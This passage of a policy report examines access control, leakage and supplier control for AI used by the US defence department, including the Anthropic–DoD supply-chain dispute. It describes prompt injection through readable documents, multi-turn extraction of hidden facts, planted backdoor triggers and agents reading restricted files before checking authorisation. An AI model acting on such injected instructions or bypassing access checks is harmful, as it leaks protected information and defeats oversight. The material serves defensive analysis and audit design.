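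If the software filters after retrieval, it searches all three reports and drops C before passing the results to the model. Suppose the search returns only the two best matches, C and A. Dropping C leaves only A, so the officer doesn't learn about the crane described in report B, even though that report is releasable. Fetching more passages than the model needs usually solves this. But a bug in the filter would let report C reach the model.

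If the system filters after generation, the model reads everything and drafts this answer: "Use berth 1, because an informant reports mines at berth 3." A filter then deletes the reason. The officer still sees the recommendation to use berth 1, which is odd because it is further from the road, and can ask what is wrong with berth 3.

A permitted answer needs its own label. It should carry the highest classification among its sources and list only the countries allowed to see all of them. An answer drawn from A and B is SECRET, REL TO USA, GBR, so the officer can't forward it to a French colleague, even though that colleague could have read A.

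### What the tests of filtering found

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested filtering before retrieval on an AI system's stored memories.

When the system checked permissions before searching, none of the 200,000 sets of material it assembled for the model contained a forbidden item. Without permission checks, 82% of 100,000 sets did. Checking first also retrieved more of the permitted evidence, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. Filtering after retrieval worked equally well in these tests, with no leaks and no lost evidence. But each test included only eight distracting items and the filter had 20 results to choose from, so it never ran short of permitted ones.

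The case for filtering first therefore rests on what happens when something fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that filtering after retrieval is not enough on its own, because the store has already released the forbidden passage and only one filter keeps it from the model. It recommends filtering during the search, adding a second filter afterwards, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a separate store. Wilcom objects to separate stores and favours a single index with strong filtering. Both can be right for different material, since a few hundred files about informants are easy to store separately but thousands of routine port reports are not.

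Filtering after generation does much worse. *Contextual Candour* (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-14B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, a policy on what it could disclose, and measured leakage of 46.5%. Leakage fell to 33.8% when the same model checked its own answers in a second pass, and to 10.4% when GPT-5.1, a stronger model, did the checking. Training the original model to follow the policy reduced leakage to 6.3%. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still be given the forbidden text.

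Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocks word-for-word copying. It stopped all long copied passages, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. They also surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that only 21 mainly measured whether protected content leaked, so a paper that reports successful "protection" may have measured something else.

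In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), the assistant can reach documents only through a fixed policy gate, which never reads the text of the request, so a persuasive prompt can't change the gate's decision. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) applies the same principle to databases and adds that the check must come before the system offers the user a choice of matches. Otherwise, if the officer asked about "the source at the port", the assistant could reply "Do you mean the harbour pilot or the customs clerk?" and reveal two informants before checking the officer's access.

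### A NOFORN report in the training data

Now suppose that engineers had trained the model further on a collection of reports that included C. Training makes small changes to many weights, and no single weight holds the sentence about berth 3, so there is no passage to label or filter out. If the officer asked about the port, the model might mention the mines even with the document store switched off. It might not, because models recall a fact that appeared once in their training data less reliably than one that appeared often, but a few failed attempts to extract the fact don't prove that it is gone.

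*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes the strict rule that a trained model may be used only if everyone in the conversation is allowed to read every document in its training set. Under this rule, a single NOFORN report among 100,000 releasable ones makes the whole model NOFORN. Removing the report from the archive afterwards doesn't change the model's status, so engineers would have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the training without the report.

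A ministry could train a separate model for each audience, but with ten partner countries there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible release lists. A cheaper option is to train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a main model that stays unchanged. Engineers could train one adapter on NATO reports, one on US-UK reports and one on NOFORN reports, and the system would load only the first two for the British officer. *Privacy Conductor* cites an earlier design of this kind, called Permissioned LLMs.

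*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) tested a version called LOCKET, in which a secret key in the request unlocks an adapter. In tests on emails, court cases and restaurant reviews, users with a valid key got answers about as good as an unprotected model's, and LOCKET greatly reduced leaks of personal data to users without one. LOCKET controls which adapter a request unlocks but not what that adapter was trained on, so a NOFORN report that somebody filed with the NATO reports would still leak.

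Other researchers keep all the knowledge in one model and alter its internal calculations according to the user's permissions. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing the weights is impractical because privileged knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from general ability. That is a good objection to splitting an existing model after training, but it has less force against adapters, because the privileged material never enters the main model.

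*Permit* (2026) also alters the model's internal calculations. At the lowest permission level, the model answered a request for a patient's details with a generic statement. But the test counted a leak only when the answer matched the protected text, so a paraphrased leak could go uncounted. For a NOFORN report, an adapter that the system never loads is much safer than a model that has been trained on the protected text and usually doesn't reveal it.

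### Wrong labels and the October pilot

All these designs depend on correct labels except the separate training sets, which depend on somebody sorting the reports correctly. A digital signature doesn't solve this, because it protects labels from tampering whether or not they are correct.

In an August 2026 notice, DoD described problems with its own labels, including outdated documentation, high error rates and frequent over-classification, along with a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, Lawrence reported. The notice sought companies to help build the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), an Air Force system. According to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, the government complained that manual classification prevents DoD from sharing data fast enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* calls over-classification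 "rampant". The institute campaigns for open government and wants more published, while DoD wants faster operations, so their agreement that over-classification is a problem carries some weight.

On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small pilot of ACME to begin within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for DoD's original classification decisions. Specially designated officials make these decisions about how sensitive a kind of information is, and everyone else who writes a report applies them. A single up-to-date reference should help those writers, because two offices with different guides can mark the same fact differently. On 24 November Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described the rollout of a system to manage the growing volume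 of classified material.

The pilot shows that DoD thinks it needs more labelling than people can do, but it doesn't yet show that software can do the job. The best public figures come from *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, for which Gelbard and Hamilton trained models on declassified government documents in 2025. Their best model recognised just over 70% of the top secret documents and marked the rest too low. It was a small language model, the scans were poor and some of the original human labels were doubtful, so current models should do better. But if 1% of the backlog were top secret, software that recognised 99% of those pages would still mark 14,000 pages too low.

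Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mistakes in both directions and help information reach coalition partners. He also warned that AI might misclassify information faster than people do, and questioned how short the pilot seemed. Supporters can reply that most of the material isn't very sensitive, which Wallin accepts, and that human reviewers could concentrate on the most important documents.

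They can add that sealed networks also need correct labels, because staff use the same markings to decide what to copy onto each one. But marking a report too low does more damage on a shared network. If somebody marks a NOFORN report as releasable there, the British officer's assistant would quote it within seconds, whereas no foreigner would see it on a network that only Americans use. To learn how serious this is, DoD could have two experienced officers independently label the same sample of documents. The labels they agree on would serve as an answer key for scoring both ACME and ordinary staff. DoD should count labels that are too low separately from those that are too high, since one overall error rate would not distinguish them.

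### Secrets pieced together from permitted facts

Even perfect labels protect documents only one at a time. A fuel order, a list of cancelled leave and a tide table might each be unclassified but could together reveal the date of a landing. US rules allow officials to classify such a combination, but somebody has to notice it first, and 1,000 reports contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

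People have always been able to combine such facts, but an AI assistant makes it quick. A user could even do it unintentionally, with an ordinary request to summarise the week's logistics. Wallin raised a related worry about the pilot, that faster declassification would give adversaries more facts to combine.

The usual reply is to make the policy depend on what a user has already read. After the officer opens the fuel order and the leave list, the system could require approval before showing the tide table. This works for combinations somebody has thought of. A second model could look for others by checking whether each answer seems to reveal more than its sources do, but it would be another filter after generation, with the weaknesses of that approach. A sealed network doesn't prevent the inference either, although it limits who can make it. This objection has no convincing technical answer,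 and the most sensitive operations may need to keep even their routine paperwork out of the shared index.

### Agents with more rights than their users

If an agent that serves a whole headquarters searches under its own account, the British officer can get report C by asking the agent for it. The agent should be able to read only what both it and the officer are allowed to read. In a group conversation, it should be able to read only what every participant is allowed to read.

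Agents don't reliably observe such limits unprompted. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested whether agents doing office work notice that they need authorisation before they read something, and found that they often read first. With a checklist of what to verify, every model handled between 97.2% and 100% of the restricted tasks correctly, so the agents could apply the rule but often didn't recognise in advance that it applied. A checklist is a simple improvement, but if the archive itself blocks unauthorised requests, the restriction holds whether or not the agent has noticed it.

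Limiting an agent's rights doesn't stop it from misusing the rights it has. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that hidden instructions also work when they are in a document the user is allowed to read. An agent following them might send report B to somebody who isn't American or British. To prevent that, the mail system has to compare the label on the outgoing message with the recipient's attributes, as the archive does for a reader.

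### Delay at the tactical edge

Checking every request takes time and connectivity, and a unit at the front may have little of either. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, so a request sent this way to a distant key server and its reply take about half a second. If an answer draws on 20 encrypted passages and the software requests the keys one after another, an officer waits about ten seconds. Requesting all the keys at once cuts the wait to about half a second, which is tolerable.

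A broken connection is worse, because the key server can't release any keys. The unit could store keys and permissions locally for, say, 24 hours, but then someone whose access ends in the morning could keep reading until the next day. An enemy who captured the equipment would also get the stored keys. DoD's strategy tells planners to account for the effects of zero trust in the tactical environment, and the Air Force is looking for automated ways to handle several classification levels there, according to GovConWire's *Why Multi-Level Security Is Critical in the Air Force's Push*.

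The equipment is also hard to run. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads DISA, said in a speech that it "is a dream" to give a command a complex zero trust system without training and expect it to get the right data to the right place (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*).

 Stanton said DISA was building the training in parallel with the system.

An exercise could measure these drawbacks. The organisers would plant marked test reports in the archive and cut the link at intervals. They would count how many reports reached people who shouldn't have them, how many permitted requests the system refused, and how long staff waited. The refusals matter as much as the leaks, because staff who can't get a report they need will look for a way around the controls.

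Stanton proposes letting commanders take more risk within their own areas. A corps commander could share data locally without meeting every rule of SIPRNet, the wider secret network, and a security appliance would inspect any data leaving the commander's area for the rest of that network. Front-line units could share data faster, and a mistake there wouldn't spread. But protection would again depend partly on a guarded boundary, this time around a corps rather than a country.

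## Who controls a deployed model: its developer or the armed forces

Labels and sealed networks help DoD control what its own people see, but they don't determine whether the company that built a model may limit how DoD uses it. Anthropic lost an agreement worth up to $200 million over that question in early 2026, and the dispute later led two federal courts to opposite conclusions.

Anthropic refused to permit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a target, decide that the conditions for attacking it are met and launch the strike by itself. DoD wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. OpenAI, meanwhile, signed an agreement that gave DoD the wording it wanted but kept OpenAI's own filters running.

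### OpenAI keeps its filters

OpenAI reached its agreement with DoD for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the same day DoD broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

OpenAI's model for the Department of Defense (DoD) runs only in the cloud, never on devices in the field. OpenAI runs the safety stack and can update its classifiers while DoD is using the model. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. If DoD breaks the contract, OpenAI can end it.

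The best argument for this arrangement is that a limit means little unless someone outside the chain of command can see whether DoD respects it. OpenAI uses this argument to criticize its rivals, which it says have relied mainly on usage policies. Filters also need updates because users keep finding new ways to phrase forbidden requests.

The contract is looser than the list of forbidden uses. DoD may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or DoD policy requires human control, which suggests that DoD could weaken the limit by changing its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. In the extracts it published, however, the only dated DoD policy is a 2023 directive cited for its testing requirements, and the wording on human control has no date.

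On 2 March OpenAI and DoD added a clause that bars DoD from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data it has bought. Covering purchased data closed an important gap, since data brokers sell phone-location records that the government would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. DoD also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

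OpenAI's rule that its models run only in the cloud excludes some autonomous weapons but not all. OpenAI is confident that its model can't power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a copy of the model on board or nearby. This is true of a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but a model in a distant data centre could pick targets for a drone with a working link. The rule would probably also keep OpenAI's models out of the server containers that DoD wants near the troops.

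Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. He was writing about a competitor that had just announced a deal with the Pentagon, so the remark is weak evidence on its own. A fair test would measure the share of forbidden requests that the filters catch, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include that figure.

### Anthropic hands over a fixed copy

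DoD had used Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security customers, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described the arrangement in a March 2026 court declaration. Judge Rita Lin treated a later version of his account as undisputed in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

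According to Ramasamy, Anthropic delivers the model to DoD or to a main contractor and then has no access to it. The copy can't change by itself, and Anthropic can't read DoD's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic also can't patch Claude like ordinary software, because any change requires training a new model, which DoD and the cloud providers test before anyone installs it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, adds that the company can influence its models "only prior to operational deployment".

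The best argument for installing a fixed copy of a model on an air-gapped network is that the armed forces can be certain it will stay available. A supplier that changes its mind during a war can't alter or disable the installed model.

The drawback is that Anthropic can't enforce its own rules. Its policy for DoD already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things, and it had no way to enforce the two prohibitions that remained. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. The evidence that proved Anthropic could not sabotage a running model also proved that it could not detect or stop misuse.

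The developer keeps one kind of influence over a deployed model, through training. A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them on a sealed network with no connection to its developer. Claude Gov refuses less than the commercial version, which may decline to handle classified material, but Anthropic still chose what Claude Gov would refuse. DoD can find such refusals in testing but can't simply switch them off.

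### DoD wants any lawful use

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every DoD contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over DoD. He said he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it didn't agree within three days, or that DoD might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national security requires.

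The best argument for DoD's position rests on accountability and reliability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. A commander also needs to know before an operation that the software will work. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* of the "operational uncertainty" that follows when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed the only outside brief on DoD's side in the appeal.

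Emil Michael, DoD's research chief, recalled that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said DoD would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and read the remark as an offer to relax the policy. It may have been, but an exception that requires a phone call would still be useless to officers under missile attack.

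The weakness of "any lawful use" is that the law may not cover what AI makes possible. Anthropic argued that AI changes what the government can do with data about Americans in ways existing law was not written to address. DoD's lawyers are also the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret. Inspectors, Congress and the courts can correct them, but usually long afterwards.

DoD also guards against a supplier's veto by using several suppliers, which is one purpose of its May 2026 agreements with eight companies. This works only if the companies set different limits on use, but OpenAI says several leading developers generally share its three prohibitions.

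### Protection against misuse or a means of sabotage

A developer that can update the filter on a deployed model can block unlawful requests, but also lawful ones, by mistake or on purpose. The dispute is over whether this access does more to prevent misuse or to enable sabotage.

DoD's choices suggest that its main concern wasn't whether a developer could alter a deployed system. On the day it denounced Anthropic, which could not alter a running model, DoD agreed to terms under which OpenAI could keep updating the filters around one. OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, and Anthropic had not. DoD could reply that this kind of access is dangerous only when it doesn't trust the company. That position is coherent, but DoD could lose trust in a company before their contract changes. For example, OpenAI could have new leaders next year, and its filters would still be in place.

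Anyone who hacked OpenAI's update system, or recruited one of its engineers, could also reach the model through an update. DoD therefore needs to check every update to a developer-controlled model, even if the developer is entirely honest.

### Two laws and two courts

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The laws look similar, but their definitions differ, and different courts review them.

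| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might do the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" information technology |
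| Court in this dispute | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for DoD, by 2 to 1 |

Both laws require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Either designation is enough to keep Claude out of national security systems, so Anthropic needed to win both cases. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) points out that the August ruling vacated one designation and left the other standing. MeriTalk reported that after the April order, defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for DoD but could use it elsewhere, and other government agencies could keep using it.

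### The government's argument about updates

DoD based its technical case on a four-page memo that Michael signed on 2 March. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain backdoors.

By the summer the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI. It argued instead that Anthropic might alter the next model before delivery, in ways DoD would not detect.

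A developer could in principle carry out such an attack by planting a hidden trigger during training. Lin answered that DoD tests each model on the kinds of tasks it plans to use the model for, and decides when to install a new one. The government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. DoD had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, but did not claim to have found any.

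Lin's answer is more convincing legally than technically. The government had to give reasons for its fear and failed to, but that doesn't prove that the tests would catch a planted trigger. DoD can't be sure they would catch one in models from OpenAI, Google and xAI either, so the argument about future updates supports testing every supplier rather than excluding one.

Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. DoD's behaviour also weakened its case. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on the company's newer model, Mythos. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public.

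### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

On 8 April, the appeals court left the § 4713 designation in force while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with DoD's supply of AI during a war. The court was deciding who should bear the risk in the meantime, so its order is little evidence of whether Claude was dangerous.

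At the hearing in May, two of the three judges were already concerned that the model was unpredictable or opaque, an issue separate from remote access. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Judge Gregory Katsas said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

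Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's 25 September ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. The ruling gives two main factual grounds for the designation. First, Anthropic admits training Claude not to do certain things, and these restrictions have more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Second, a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad left DoD unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

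Neither ground requires a backdoor or a kill switch. On this view, a supplier's openly chosen limits can be a supply chain risk if DoD can't predict when they will apply. The wording of § 4713 makes that easier to argue, because "any person" may "manipulate" a product without being an enemy. But in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats. Anthropic's brief lists the examples Congress had in mind: a Russian antivirus company and two Chinese telecoms equipment makers.

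The two courts also read the incidents differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The Northern District of California noted that the agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and that Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive, whom Michael did not name, commented on it to a software supplier. Amodei told DoD before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. These incidents are weak evidence of a plan to commit sabotage, and somewhat better evidence that DoD could not always tell in advance what Anthropic's rules meant.

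The judges also disagreed about DoD's motive. Extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) show that Katsas attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, since DoD had tolerated the company's public advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025. Lin pointed out that DoD had tolerated the usage restrictions for about as long and mentioned a supply chain risk only once the dispute was public. The refusal and the publicity came within days of each other, so one can't tell from the timing which mattered more. The third appeals judge, Karen Henderson, didn't address this question because she had concluded that the law did not authorise DoD's action.

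On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned of uncertainty for other contractors.

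The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for this forecast, because full appeals courts turn down most such requests. The § 4713 designation stands until the court acts.

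### The move off Claude

Hegseth gave DoD up to six months to stop using Claude. A memo in early March set the limit at 180 days, which ended at the start of September. The migration was about 90% complete that month, and Vincent reported that DoD expected to move the last classified work by October. Maven had switched earlier.

DoD relied for about half a year on a model that it had officially labelled a security risk, partly during the war against Iran. Anthropic cited the transition period as proof that there was no emergency. DoD can fairly answer that removing the model overnight might have done more harm than leaving it in place, but that risk shows how dependent DoD had become on the model. If a second model had already been connected to the same classified systems, DoD could have switched much faster and bargained from a stronger position.

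Keeping a second supplier ready takes money and time. Each model needs its own security approval, servers and testing, and ChatGPT launched on GenAI.mil more than six months after its announcement. Each supplier also adds another company whose staff or software an enemy could corrupt. Even so, the migration is good evidence for having at least two suppliers, whichever side should control the filters. A second supplier also helps a developer that needs to replace a faulty model, because DoD can switch that model off and use the other one.

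### One forbidden request

Suppose an analyst has bought phone-location records on an approved system and asks the model to list the Americans who attended a protest, with their home addresses. The access controls let the request through because the analyst's smart card, clearance and access token are all valid and the analyst is allowed to see the records.

| Arrangement | Who sees the request | What can stop it | Who has the last word |
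|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | DoD's log, OpenAI's classifiers and possibly its cleared staff | The model's training, OpenAI's filters, DoD's gateway | OpenAI over its filters, DoD over whether to keep the supplier |
| Anthropic's | DoD's log, with a risk score that Anthropic can't see | The model's training, DoD's gateway | DoD |
| Any lawful use, with no supplier veto | DoD's log | The model's training, DoD's gateway | DoD and its lawyers |

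If the analyst is acting alone, all three arrangements can work reasonably well. DoD wants to catch this person as much as any developer does, and it has information that a developer lacks, such as the analyst's orders. OpenAI's classifiers provide a second chance to detect the misuse, but they would have to identify the people on the list as Americans and the purpose as surveillance, and a careful analyst could split the job into several harmless-looking requests. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say whether the classifiers block a request they detect as surveillance or only flag it.

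If a senior official ordered the list and a DoD lawyer approved it, DoD's gateway would let the request through, and nobody reading the log would have a reason to object. Under Anthropic's arrangement, the request would breach the contract, but the company would probably learn of it only from a leak. The model might refuse because of its training, but the analyst could rephrase the request or try another supplier's model. With several models on one portal, analysts can in practice do whatever the most permissive one allows, unless DoD applies its own filter to all of them.

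Only OpenAI's arrangement gives an outsider a chance to object in time. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, so it could block the request even if DoD insisted it was lawful. DoD could then accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise to allow all lawful purposes, and the published extracts name nobody to settle the dispute. The same power would let OpenAI block a lawful request during a battle, which DoD said it would not accept from Anthropic.

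A developer's control over a deployed model is therefore most useful against misuse that DoD itself has approved, and less useful against a single dishonest user. As a compromise, OpenAI could write each filter update and DoD could test it, with neither able to install it alone, much as a two-person rule protects model weights. An independent inspector with a clearance could read the risk scores and report breaches to Congress. DoD would keep command of its operations, and the developer's limits would no longer depend only on a promise.

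### An audit that would settle it

The courts had to rely on written declarations that nobody tested in public. A technical audit could check whether a developer can reach a running model, whether its filters stop the right requests, and whether DoD's testers can find a hidden change. Neither DoD nor the developers should run the audit.

To check Anthropic's account, auditors would list every network connection, account and encryption key that could give the company access to an installed copy. They would then give a team of attackers everything Anthropic's staff have, from passwords to source code, and ask them to read a prompt, change an answer or stop the model. They would also compare a hash of the running weights with that of the approved copy every day for several months. If the team failed and the hashes matched, there would be no basis for fearing that the supplier could interfere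 with that installation mid-operation. If the team succeeded, it would show that Michael's original memo was right.

OpenAI's filters need a different test. Lawyers from DoD and outside government would first agree on, say, 500 forbidden requests and 500 lawful ones, including urgent requests from realistic operations. The auditors would count the forbidden requests that the filters let through and the lawful ones they block. They would also ask OpenAI to write an update that secretly blocks one kind of lawful request. The sabotage risk would be manageable if DoD noticed the change and restored the old filter within minutes. If this took days, DoD would have good reason to refuse live updates from any supplier.

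The hardest question is whether a developer could hide something in a new model. Auditors could prepare ten copies of one model and toss a coin for each to decide whether to plant a secret trigger. DoD's testers, who wouldn't know how the coins landed, would then say which copies were altered. A tester who guessed would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so a perfect score would be strong evidence that the tests work. A score near five would mean that DoD can't verify a new model from any company and would have to rely on checks during training, or on asking several suppliers' models the same question before acting on an important answer.

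## Whether ordinary cybersecurity rules are enough for AI

Auditors need a written standard to check a developer against. DoD already has hundreds of security rules for ordinary computers, and people disagree about whether AI needs separate rules.

Some argue that the existing rules cover AI if people follow them, because model weights are files, AI applications are software, and contractors already have to restrict access to files and fix flaws in software. They add that new rules would mostly create paperwork, which small suppliers often can't afford, though large companies can. Others argue that the older rules miss some of AI's vulnerabilities. Even if every password is strong and every server is patched, a rival can copy a model's abilities from its answers, and an attacker can redirect an agent by planting a document for it to read.

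### What the existing rules protect

Defence contractors that keep controlled unclassified information on their own computers must meet the 110 requirements of a NIST standard, SP 800-171, covering matters such as logins, encryption and staff training. They must also report cyber incidents to DoD within 72 hours. For years DoD mostly took companies' word that they complied. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to change that. Level 1 requires 15 basic measures, Level 2 requires all 110, and Level 3 adds further requirements.

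DoD wrote CMMC into its contracting rules with *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), a final rule published that September. DoD estimates that the rule will eventually affect 338,000 entities, including 230,000 small businesses, according to the law firm Fenwick's *A Contractor’s Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*. Companies were to assess themselves at first, and independent assessors were to begin checking many of them on 10 November 2026.

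These rules apply to systems that hold the government's information, which leaves a gap for AI. The weights of a model that a company built for the public are generally the company's own property, not controlled information. The company could meet all 110 requirements on the machines that hold DoD's documents while keeping its weights on other machines that the rules don't cover. The 72-hour reporting duty has much the same limit. DoD's cloud rules protect the copy installed on DoD's own networks, but a thief could steal a very similar model from the developer.

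Emil Michael, DoD's research chief, said in June 2026 that AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Congress had already told DoD to write a rule requiring this.

### Section 1512: a policy for DoD itself

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave DoD 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover the whole life of a system, set standards for testing and monitoring, and require training for staff. It must also address seven threats. The table compares each threat with the ordinary control that comes closest to stopping it.

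| Threat named by Congress | Closest ordinary control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Serialization attack, in which a model file runs hidden code when opened | Scan files and accept only safe formats | Little, if staff do it every time |
| Model tampering | Sign the files and check their hashes | Somebody altered the model before the developer signed it |
| Supply chain attack | Check the origin of software and parts | Somebody poisoned the training data |
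| Data leakage | Restrict and log access to documents | An answer reveals a secret in new words |
| Prompt injection | Limit what each account may do | Hidden instructions cause harm within those limits |
| Model extraction | Limit and log requests | A rival spreads the copying over many accounts |
| Jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules | Log requests under the user's name | The model still does what the prompt asks |

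Ordinary controls work well against attacks on files but much less well against attacks on a model's behaviour. The people who hid instructions in Dziemian and colleagues' contest did not need a stolen password or an unpatched server. An Army official looking for AI agents to defend the service's networks was also worried about attacks on the agents themselves. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," the official said in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026).

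Congress also ordered DoD to review its own practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in existing security measures and assess the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from "foreign countries of concern". It would therefore be the best single piece of evidence on whether ordinary cybersecurity rules are enough for AI.

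### Section 1513: a framework for contractors

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires DoD to write a framework for the physical and cyber security of the AI it acquires from suppliers. The framework must cover each system's model weights, source code, training data, methods and evaluation software, whether or not they count as controlled information. This closes much of the gap in the older rules.

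The duties would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system for DoD. They would cover both OpenAI and a 20-person firm that runs an open model for a Navy office. Congress told DoD to match the requirements to the risk and tailor them narrowly to each company's task. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. RAND proposed something close to this for its top security level.

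Both sides can find support in the law. Congress told DoD to draw on NIST's existing publications, build the framework onto CMMC as far as feasible, and design the strictest requirements for all software where it can. But it also allowed components specific to highly capable AI. DoD must weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development before it imposes any requirements.

DoD must amend its procurement regulation or "take other similar action" to make the framework binding, but Section 1513 sets no deadline for this. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when a status update to Congress was due, and that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act. CMMC requirements began appearing in contracts in late 2025, nearly six years after that act passed. At the same pace, the AI framework would become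 binding in late 2031.

### What has appeared so far

DoD does not appear to have published the policy, the report or the framework by early December 2026, though they may exist. DoD had to send the report to congressional committees but did not have to publish it, and a frank list of weaknesses in military AI would probably be classified.

DoD now treats AI as a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). But Congress wanted staff to recognise weaknesses specific to AI, and someone can learn to use AI tools without learning to recognise those weaknesses.

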